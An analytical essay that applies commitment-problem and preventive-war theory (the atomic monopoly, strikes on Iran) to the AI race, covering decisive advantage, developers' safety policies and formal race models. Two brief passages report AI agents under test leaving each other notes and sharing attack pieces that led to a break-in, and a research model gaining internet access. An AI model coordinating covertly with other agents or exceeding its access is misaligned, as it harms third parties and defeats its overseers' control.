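A *commitment problem* exists when two sides would both prefer some agreement to war, but one side would later gain by breaking it and could not be stopped. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a change in power must be before no agreement can prevent a war. In his model, two states divide something that yields a benefit every year, such as a province. Either can fight for all of it, but war permanently destroys part of its value.

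Suppose the province yields 100 a year and would yield 80 after a war. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it fights this year, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year to it. From next year its chance falls to 30 per cent. The rising state could then expect 56 a year from fighting, so it would accept nothing less. That would leave the declining state with 44.

The rising state can offer at most this year's entire 100. Over ten years the declining state would collect 100 + 9 × 44 = 496 by accepting, but it can expect 560 from fighting, so it attacks. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40, which would give the declining state 600 and the rising state 400, instead of the 240 the rising state can expect from a war this year. But the declining state can't rely on that split, because from next year its rival could get 56 a year by fighting and would not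 settle for 40.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, it would still keep 60 a year afterwards. Accepting would bring it 640, so there would be no war. Under Powell's condition, states that care enough about the future go to war when the change in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. A fall of 40 percentage points meets this condition, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. A fall of 20 points gives only 0.16, which is too low.

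The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by ten points a year, reaching 30 per cent in the fifth year, the rising state could hand over the whole revenue for the first four years. The declining state would collect 4 × 100 + 6 × 44 = 664, more than the 560 it would get from war. The rising state would agree because it would get 336 from six years at 56, but only 240 from fighting at once.

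Powell found the same problem behind preemption. A state that negotiates when it could attack immediately worsens its own odds by giving its rival the chance to strike first. He also showed that better information may not help. In 1939 Britain became increasingly confident that it understood what Hitler wanted, and it decided to fight because it was unwilling to give him that much. The reasoning applies to any lead that lets its holder demand more, and some people argue that this includes the American lead in AI.

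### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build some eventually. In 1946 they proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would give up its bombs and the United Nations would control nuclear industry everywhere. Stalin, who had started a bomb programme in 1943, refused. According to the Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, a cynic could have seen the plan as a way to preserve the American advantage. Only the United States had ever built a bomb, so it would probably have won the race to build more if the agreement had collapsed.

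Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was willing to threaten the Soviet Union with war, and to carry out the threat, because he thought a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be far less terrible than a later one in which both did. After 1949 he called for accommodation with the communist countries, and critics accused him of hypocrisy. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester thought the change might have been logical, because the threat no longer made sense once the Soviet Union could destroy London or New York.

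Winston Churchill, then out of office, held similar views. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, and the mathematician John von Neumann sometimes did too. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how the idea reached the White House. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, agreed that President Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him.

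Truman never adopted the idea, and wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." His government also had practical reasons to wait. Military planners assumed they had many bombs when the country had nine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. A military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Many American scientists also thought a Soviet bomb was further off than it was.

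The Office of Net Assessment study treats these reasons as incomplete. A government determined to keep its monopoly could have built more bombs and kept larger armies, and Japan had surrendered after two bombs. The study gives most weight to Americans' aversion to starting a war. The dates support part of this argument. The historian David Holloway dates the committee's report to May 1949, so its findings can't explain restraint in 1946. But the aversion is hard to separate from the belief that there was plenty of time, because leaders who expect a rival to need several more years can refuse to attack without giving up the option of attacking later.

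According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, American intelligence gave no warning before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Calls for preventive war then grew louder, because the Soviet Union did not yet have a large arsenal. In April 1950 *NSC-68*, a secret National Security Council strategy review, cited CIA estimates that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of that year and 200 by mid-1954. *NSC-68* also predicted that the Soviet Union would break agreements whenever it could do so safely, and recommended only agreements whose violation the United States could detect and answer.

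In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended in an interview that the country attack the Soviet Union, and the Air Force removed him from his post. *Winged Defiance*, a dissertation on the Air Force, describes senior officers who drafted plans for preventive war and pressed them on civilian leaders, against the stated policy of two presidents. In 1954 a planning group under the Joint Chiefs suggested that President Eisenhower consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. That autumn he approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

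Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this. The Pentagon study found that remarkably few responsible people raised the idea before 1949. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012) on his work, Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was stronger than many scholars had believed. His essay *A "Wasting Asset"* follows American strategy from 1949 to 1954. The two views are more compatible than they seem, since the study concentrates on the years of the monopoly and the essay on the years after it.

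The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Waiting turned out far better than the advocates of war had feared. Their case would look much stronger if a nuclear war happened. Even then, an attack in 1947 might only have postponed the problem, and Quester judged that it would have been far from a permanent solution.

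### Waiting until the rival looks close

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that watches, with imperfect information, as a rival tries to build nuclear weapons. If the two reach no deal, the watching state waits while success looks distant and attacks when it looks near. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out, so it may find out too late or attack a programme that has made little progress. Once the rival has the weapon there is no war, but the watching state must accept worse terms in their disputes.

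The watching state can reasonably wait because many programmes fail without an attack. Suppose that it loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if its rival gets a bomb, and that half of all programmes stall. If it attacks early, it always loses 20. If it waits, it loses nothing when the programme stalls. When the programme does not stall, and the state has an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time to attack, its average loss is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36. The average over all programmes is 18, so waiting is slightly better. If the chance of noticing in time drops below 75 per cent, an early attack is better.

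Better intelligence makes waiting safer in this example, but it can have other effects when the rival also makes choices. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe concluded that better intelligence, sabotage or a stronger ability to attack might discourage some states from seeking nuclear weapons but encourage others.

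Their model fits the American monopoly in part. The United States waited while a Soviet bomb looked distant, failed to anticipate its arrival and did not attack afterwards. But Truman rejected preventive war on principle, so he might well have held back even if he had known about the test a month in advance. The model also assumes that the danger of war ends once the rival has the weapon, whereas calls in Washington for an attack were loudest in the following years, from officials who worried more about a Soviet arsenal of two hundred bombs than about the first bomb.

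### Iran's shrinking breakout time

Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The agreement aimed to extend this to a year to give inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to respond. If inspectors needed a month and governments needed six to agree on a response, a year would leave five months to spare, but three months would be too short.

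The time Iran needed to make enough uranium for a bomb later fell to about a week, which removed that margin. Inspectors should normally check uranium that is close to weapons grade once a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so Iran could in principle have made enough between two visits. The remaining work on a weapon would have taken longer, but Iran could have done it in small buildings that are much harder to find than an enrichment plant.

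By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent needed for a weapon. With further enrichment, this was enough for up to ten bombs. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in during the next twelve days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The Israeli attack was preventive, because its purpose was to stop Iran from getting a weapon later, though Israeli officials called it preemptive.

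Bas and Coe's model explains why the attack came when Iran was close to a bomb, but not why it came that year. Breakout time had been weeks or less for about three years, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Attacking had become less risky for Israel in 2024, when it badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences. Israel also had more to fear from a small arsenal than the United States did, because a few bombs could destroy most of a small country.

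Other attackers have sometimes struck before a bomb was close. According to an introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have carried out more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targets were officially peaceful and open to IAEA inspectors. Israel bombed Osirak in 1981 partly because Iraq would soon start the reactor, after which an attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

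### When an attack only buys time

An attack is worth less if the rival can rebuild. In the example above, attacking early meant a loss of 20 and waiting meant an average loss of 18. If each attack had to be repeated once, the losses would be 40 and 26, so the case for waiting would be much stronger. Powell argued that a state may instead attack because guarding against a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. That argument is much weaker if the attack leaves the threat in place.

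After 1981 Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. In Iran, the United States and Israel struck again eight months after the first attack, on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. This second attack fits Bas and Coe's model poorly, because the main enrichment plants were already in ruins. The American government's stated reasons included a threat it called imminent and a wish to change Iran's government.

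In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the war and began negotiating a permanent one. The head of the IAEA said Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need very strong verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed plants.

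The attacks lengthened Iran's lead time by destroying equipment, but they also lengthened everyone else's detection lag. The IAEA has not been able to check the stock of 60 per cent uranium since June 2025. It had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Before the attacks, the watching governments knew fairly well how much uranium Iran had. Now they have to guess how much of it Iran could still use, and a government that can't tell how close its rival is has less reason to trust that waiting is safe.

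A deal could restore some of that knowledge, but its timing affects what each side will accept. In later work Bas and Coe argued that deals to stop a weapons programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one has to be more generous and backed by the threat of immediate attack. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep building. The 2015 agreement with Iran, reached when it was two to three months from having enough uranium for a bomb, looks like a late deal.

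The commitment problem now affects both sides. Iran can't convince the United States that it will never build a bomb, and the United States can't convince Iran that it won't attack again. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential. If inspectors found the missing uranium and their findings leaked, the United States and Israel would know where to strike.

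## Is launching an AI system first like striking first?

When an AI developer releases a new model, its rivals still have all the researchers, computers and models they had the day before, whereas Iran had fewer working enrichment plants after Israel and the United States bombed them. A launch could resemble a first strike only if it took away the rivals' ability to respond. Writers who take the comparison seriously suggest that the leader's AI might speed up its own improvement until nobody could catch up, or might produce weapons that disarm an enemy.

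### How a small lead could grow

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sets out the argument about self-improvement. Human researchers now set the pace of AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work, progress depends on how good those systems are, so the developer with the best one advances faster than everyone else. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this down, though AI might also help to design better chips.

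Suppose a leader is three months ahead of a follower, and research speed doubles after every block of progress that would take twelve months at today's pace. The leader completes the first block in twelve months, the second in six and the third in three. The follower completes each block three months after the leader.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's progress, in months at today's pace | Follower's progress | Gap |
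|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 18 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 21 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The follower stays three months behind, but the gap in capability between the two systems quadruples. Whether that matters depends on what the leader can do in three months with a system that is a year's worth of progress better. If the leader can only sell more subscriptions, the follower will match that system three months later, but if the leader can sabotage the follower or win a war, the follower may never match it.

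Anthropic has said it expects something like this acceleration. Its voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), include a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, and AI's contribution plausibly explains much of the increase. AI merely making up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it might be approaching this threshold, and on 10 November it said the threshold should be treated as reached, according to the Romanian technology site Playtech. Anthropic based the change partly on what it expected from its next models, and had not reported a system that could improve itself without human help.

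### Who expects a decisive advantage?

A *decisive advantage*, often called a "decisive strategic advantage", is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. Amadori and colleagues sort experts into three camps by what they expect from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. The dominance camp expects the first developer to control the system and gain a decisive advantage from it. The extinction camp agrees that the system would be that powerful but expects its makers to lose control of it. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work without allowing any country to dominate the rest.

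Only the dominance view gives a developer a clear reason to hurry. A developer who expects to lose control of the system gains nothing by launching first, unless a rival would otherwise launch equally unprepared. Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won such a race might become unstable, because whoever controlled the system could use it to seize power at home.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for dominance in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared the advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, which he put at twenty to thirty years. The two armies were of similar size, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and had 292 dead, while Iraq had at least 20,000. He thought superintelligent systems could do a century of military research in under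 a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be enough for a similar victory, or a few months if progress were very fast.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the winner takes everything, each country has a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first. The winner would get the whole prize but share the risk of catastrophe with everyone, so both countries would run a risk that no ordinary company would accept. This argument assumes that the rival will launch an equally dangerous system anyway. Launching first adds little danger if that is true, but it creates the danger if the rival would have waited.

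Aschenbrenner reached a different conclusion from the same premise. He wanted the United States to build a large lead and then use part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point. A country two years ahead could do that and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall behind. A decisive advantage therefore gives the leading country a reason to hurry at first, and a long enough lead lets it slow down later.

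### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to dominance, because the ability to retaliate after an attack limits what others can force a country to do. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that this limit would probably hold. They pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital.

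An attacker could try to destroy all the defender's weapons before launch, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or shoot down the missiles. Submarines make the first approach very hard, because they are difficult to find and a single survivor might carry 200 warheads. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

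The attacker would need to find all of the country's submarines at once. Suppose a country has twelve at sea and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the rival has only a 54 per cent chance of finding all twelve. Even at 99 per cent each, it would miss at least one submarine about one time in nine.

Missiles on trucks are easier to find, and Winter-Levy thinks that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. But Lalwani noted that a defender can hide trucks under netting, move them at night or build decoys. Missile defence has a similar problem, because decoys cost less than interceptors. A cyberattack on the command network looks more promising, because it only has to delay retaliation while the attacker hunts down the remaining launchers. But nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real network without risking war, and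 some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead or cut off.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about very fast progress. Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that what matters is whether AI creates new military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. This resembles the waiting condition for armies. Suppose the leader needs five years to cover an ocean with sensors, and its rival notices after one year and needs two more to build decoys and quieter submarines. The rival is ready two years before the leader finishes. If AI cuts the leader's five years to two, the rival is a year too late. Detection could also take longer, because a country that used AI only to analyse intelligence it already had would give its rival little to see.

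Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers this danger more likely. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, letting the leader build what it needs for a disarming strike faster than a rival with weaker AI could respond. Both his argument and Winter-Levy and Lalwani's depend on whether hiding weapons stays cheaper than finding them. For example, if a decoy costs the defender 1 unit and costs the attacker 5 units to check and destroy, the defender can exhaust the attacker, but if only the attacker's cost falls, to 0.5 units, the attacker can exhaust the defender.

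The political scientist Erica Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that racing may be unwise whether or not nuclear deterrence survives. If it survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if it fails, countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate will take great risks to keep it, whoever wins.

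A company releasing a chatbot is not like a first strike. A government programme that secretly used advanced AI to locate a rival's submarines would be much closer to preparing one, and it would have no public launch date.

### Four ways a launch differs from a strike

A developer caught unprepared by a rival's launch loses some customers but can usually release its own system the next month, whereas an army attacked before it is ready may be destroyed. The preemptive motive is therefore small, although the prospect of extra revenue may still be a strong reason to hurry. Developers are more like the firms in the technology-adoption model than the duellists. In that model, a firm with a clear cost advantage could often wait because its weaker rival preferred to adopt second.

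An unready launch can also harm the launcher. An attacker wants its weapons to do damage, but a developer whose model helps a criminal or breaks into another company's computers has to deal with the customers, lawsuits and regulators that follow. This gives the developer a reason to wait, but too weak a reason when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose that launching early brings a company a gain of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident causing 100 in harm, of which the company would bear a tenth. The company's expected loss is 1, so it launches, although the total expected loss is 10.

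Developers also launch repeatedly, so a company that loses one round can win the next. If a model causes problems, the company can restrict it or take it offline. A short delay therefore does a company little harm. In August 2026 the leading American developers agreed to a voluntary arrangement under which they could give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A general planning a first strike would not submit the plan to a month of outside review. But nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download, or undo an attack that the model has already helped carry out. Repeated launches can also keep developers in a hurry, because another one is always coming.

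The fourth difference makes waiting harder. Developers can use a model internally for months before rivals know what it can do. OpenAI's security researchers traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving each other notes. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared parts of attacks. Outsiders learned about the model through the damage it did. Nolan calls internal use a blind spot in many earlier AI governance proposals. The August arrangement reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it, but only for models that a company chooses to submit.

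If using an AI system for research can compound a developer's lead, the advantage goes to the developer that first has the system and uses it this way, whether or not it sells access. Releasing the model could even shrink the lead, because followers could learn from it. The fear of a decisive advantage is therefore mainly a reason to hurry training and internal use, while the reasons to hurry a public launch are mostly commercial. A developer that delays a release but keeps using the model for research gives up revenue without slowing the part of the race that worries its rivals most.

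Players in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model waited longer on average when they could not see each other's results, so hidden progress does not always cause more haste. But those players could claim a payoff only once, whereas an AI developer that suspects a rival of secretly pulling ahead can respond immediately by spending more on training and testing less.

### Holding back a chatbot in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began to offer the model once the gap with publicly available systems had narrowed. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but let the public try it only in a very limited form. In December 2022, its executives told staff that a company of Google's size had more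 to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave false answers.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots before its next major model, GPT-4, was ready, so staff built one on an older model in about two weeks. This was a preemptive launch in the sense used here, although the rival OpenAI feared most may not have been planning a launch. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

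Google's management declared a "code red". In February 2023 it announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement in which Bard made a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later. Google and Anthropic had both held back, but they were in the market less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

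Anthropic had waited about a year and lost the chance to introduce the public to chatbots, but it could still compete. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) describes it as having overtaken OpenAI, helped by its programming tool Claude Code. Google lost more, at least for a while, because people could ask ChatGPT questions they would have typed into Google's search engine. Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that Google had needed about a year and a half to mount a serious challenge. The $100 billion fall is a poor measure of the harm from waiting, because investors were reacting to a mistake in a rushed launch.

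The episode fits the commercial models better than the military ones. Launching second was harmful but survivable, and two companies that had been cautious for a year gave up that caution within months of a third company's launch. The episode provides little evidence about a race in which AI does the research, because none of the 2022 systems could do research.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

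In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to account for this kind of pressure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability only with sufficient safeguards, and to apply safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level. A new clause, which Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

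The clause applies only after a rival has released a system, which everyone can see, so it is safer than a rule based on suspicion. But a careless competitor could still lower the standard for a careful one, and OpenAI would judge whether its own conditions were met.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that it would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and read it as a sign that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did too. But neither executive gave anything up by saying this, and a developer that intended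 to race would have had reason to say the same.

A month later Anthropic dropped its own unconditional pledge, which had required it to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be confident that the AI was safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing protections, but GovAI's initial reaction was still rather negative.

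The July 2026 version of the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all such competitors can show that they contain catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
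| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances. The two promises to delay cover only models above the research-acceleration threshold described earlier, but the promise to match a better safeguard isn't limited to those models.

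The first promise resembles safe waiting, but it obliges Anthropic to wait only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Such evidence will be rare, since rivals can use models internally for months without announcing them. The promise can also lapse before the safety work is done. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make its model safe, its lead will stop being significant well before the sixth month, and its commitment to delay will end then.

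The promises to delay became relevant on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that the threshold should be treated as reached. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of Anthropic's pre-listing prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company did not intend to slow frontier AI development on its own. The company also told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI. Those statements leave little room for a long delay, however large Anthropic's lead. In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down together.

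### Restricted releases and pauses in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. How much time they had depended on how far ahead Anthropic was. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it roughly as capable as Mythos Preview in its cyber tests.

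A head start of a few weeks was enough to fix some of the worst flaws but not to repair the world's software. Anthropic also gave up what it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The loss is hard to see in the accounts, since revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz thought this growth was slow by Anthropic's standards, but attributed that to problems with the models it did sell and to stronger competition from OpenAI.

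OpenAI held back three times in the following months, each time because of something its own models had done. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company said it had changed its safety practices after the Hugging Face break-in and after finding that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for about two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that containing such models may take a lot of computing power that the company could otherwise use for training or customers.

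The next pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In the same period it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did badly in safety tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

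Together the two pauses stopped some of OpenAI's most important training for less than a month, and shelving GPT-6.1 delayed its next major release by about as long. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on sale in the meantime. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, and the Los Angeles Times reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had linked this to mounting safety risks. Postponing the listing may be the larger setback, though it is hard to separate from the year's other troubles, and a company can list later.

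OpenAI did all this while its rivals kept working, and without invoking the clause that would have let it relax its safeguards. It stopped because it feared releasing or training a model it could not control, which is the second of the four differences between a launch and a strike. That fear can hold a developer back for weeks after an accident. Neither pause shows whether OpenAI would have stopped for six months, or whether it would have stopped at all if nothing had gone wrong.

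## Do models of the AI race predict that a leader will slow down?

OpenAI paused its training in 2026 only after something had gone wrong. Economists have used formal models to study whether a leading developer would slow down before anything went wrong, while its rivals were still racing.

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Several teams with different capabilities each decide, once, how careful to be. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. Suppose zero care makes a disaster certain, a care level of 1 removes the risk, and a team gets nothing if its rival wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 facing a rival at 0.6 can choose a care level of almost 0.3 and still be sure of winning, which cuts the risk to about 70 per cent.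 If the rival is at 0.85, the leader can choose a care level of only about 0.05 and still be sure of winning, which leaves the risk at about 95 per cent.

In this model, a team can use its lead to improve safety, as Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied how uncertainty about rivals with unequal capabilities affects competing states' investment in safety. Teams in the 2016 model never see or respond to a rival slowing down, while the newer models are largely about such responses.

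### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

A disaster that would ruin both rivals might seem a good reason for both to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference to either of them. In his model, two equal rivals can each launch an advanced AI system at any time, at a cost of *I*. The system works safely with probability *π*, and then the first to launch gains *V* and the other gains nothing. Otherwise both lose *D*, whichever of them launched. On average, each option is worth:

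- launching first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival launch first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a player launches first or lets its rival launch, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a safe system would be worth 100 to the side that launches first, launching costs 10, the system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 500. Launching first is worth 50 − 250 − 10 = −210 and letting the rival launch is worth −250, so launching is better by 40. If a disaster would cost 5,000, the two values are −2,460 and −2,500, and the difference is still 40.

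With the original numbers, launching is better than letting the rival launch whenever the system is worth more than 20, but it is better than no launch at all only when the system is worth more than 520. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens this region because it raises the upper limit, while the lower limit stays at 20.

Like the Lowy Institute's argument about rushing out unsafe systems, this one depends on the rival launching anyway. If neither side launched, both would get 0, which is far better than −210. Tan assumes the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the first-move advantage. The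 size of the disaster therefore matters as long as each side can still expect the other to hold back.

The loss also stops cancelling out when a developer believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own launch has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 per cent. Launching first is then worth −150 instead of −210, which is 100 better than letting the rival go first. If the loss from a disaster is 5,000, launching first is 550 better. The developers most worried about a catastrophe may therefore hurry the most. A developer that is right about both its own safety and its rival's plans does reduce the risk by going first, although Tan treats this as a trap.

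Tan proposes two ways to close the region. One is to make the launcher alone liable, because a loss that only one side bears doesn't cancel out. If the launcher would lose an extra 100 in a disaster, it would race to launch only if the system were worth at least 120, up from 20. To make it wait until launching would benefit the two rivals combined, the extra loss would have to be 1,000, twice what a disaster costs each of them. Nobody could enforce such a penalty after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. He accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

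The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received about 49 per cent of the gains from a safe launch, the leader in this example would wait as long as it would under the 1,000 penalty. With an equal split, neither side would have any reason to launch first.

Tan also considers a leader with a proven lead, though without equations. If reliable monitoring showed the follower was still far from being able to launch, the leader could stop worrying about the race and launch only when the system was worth the risk. But a follower that learned the leader was nearly ready might rush out an unfinished system to avoid losing everything.

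He predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. OpenAI did stop training after limited accidents, which fits this prediction poorly. But each pause lasted only a few weeks, and nobody expected the race to end in that time.

### How far do two equal firms go?

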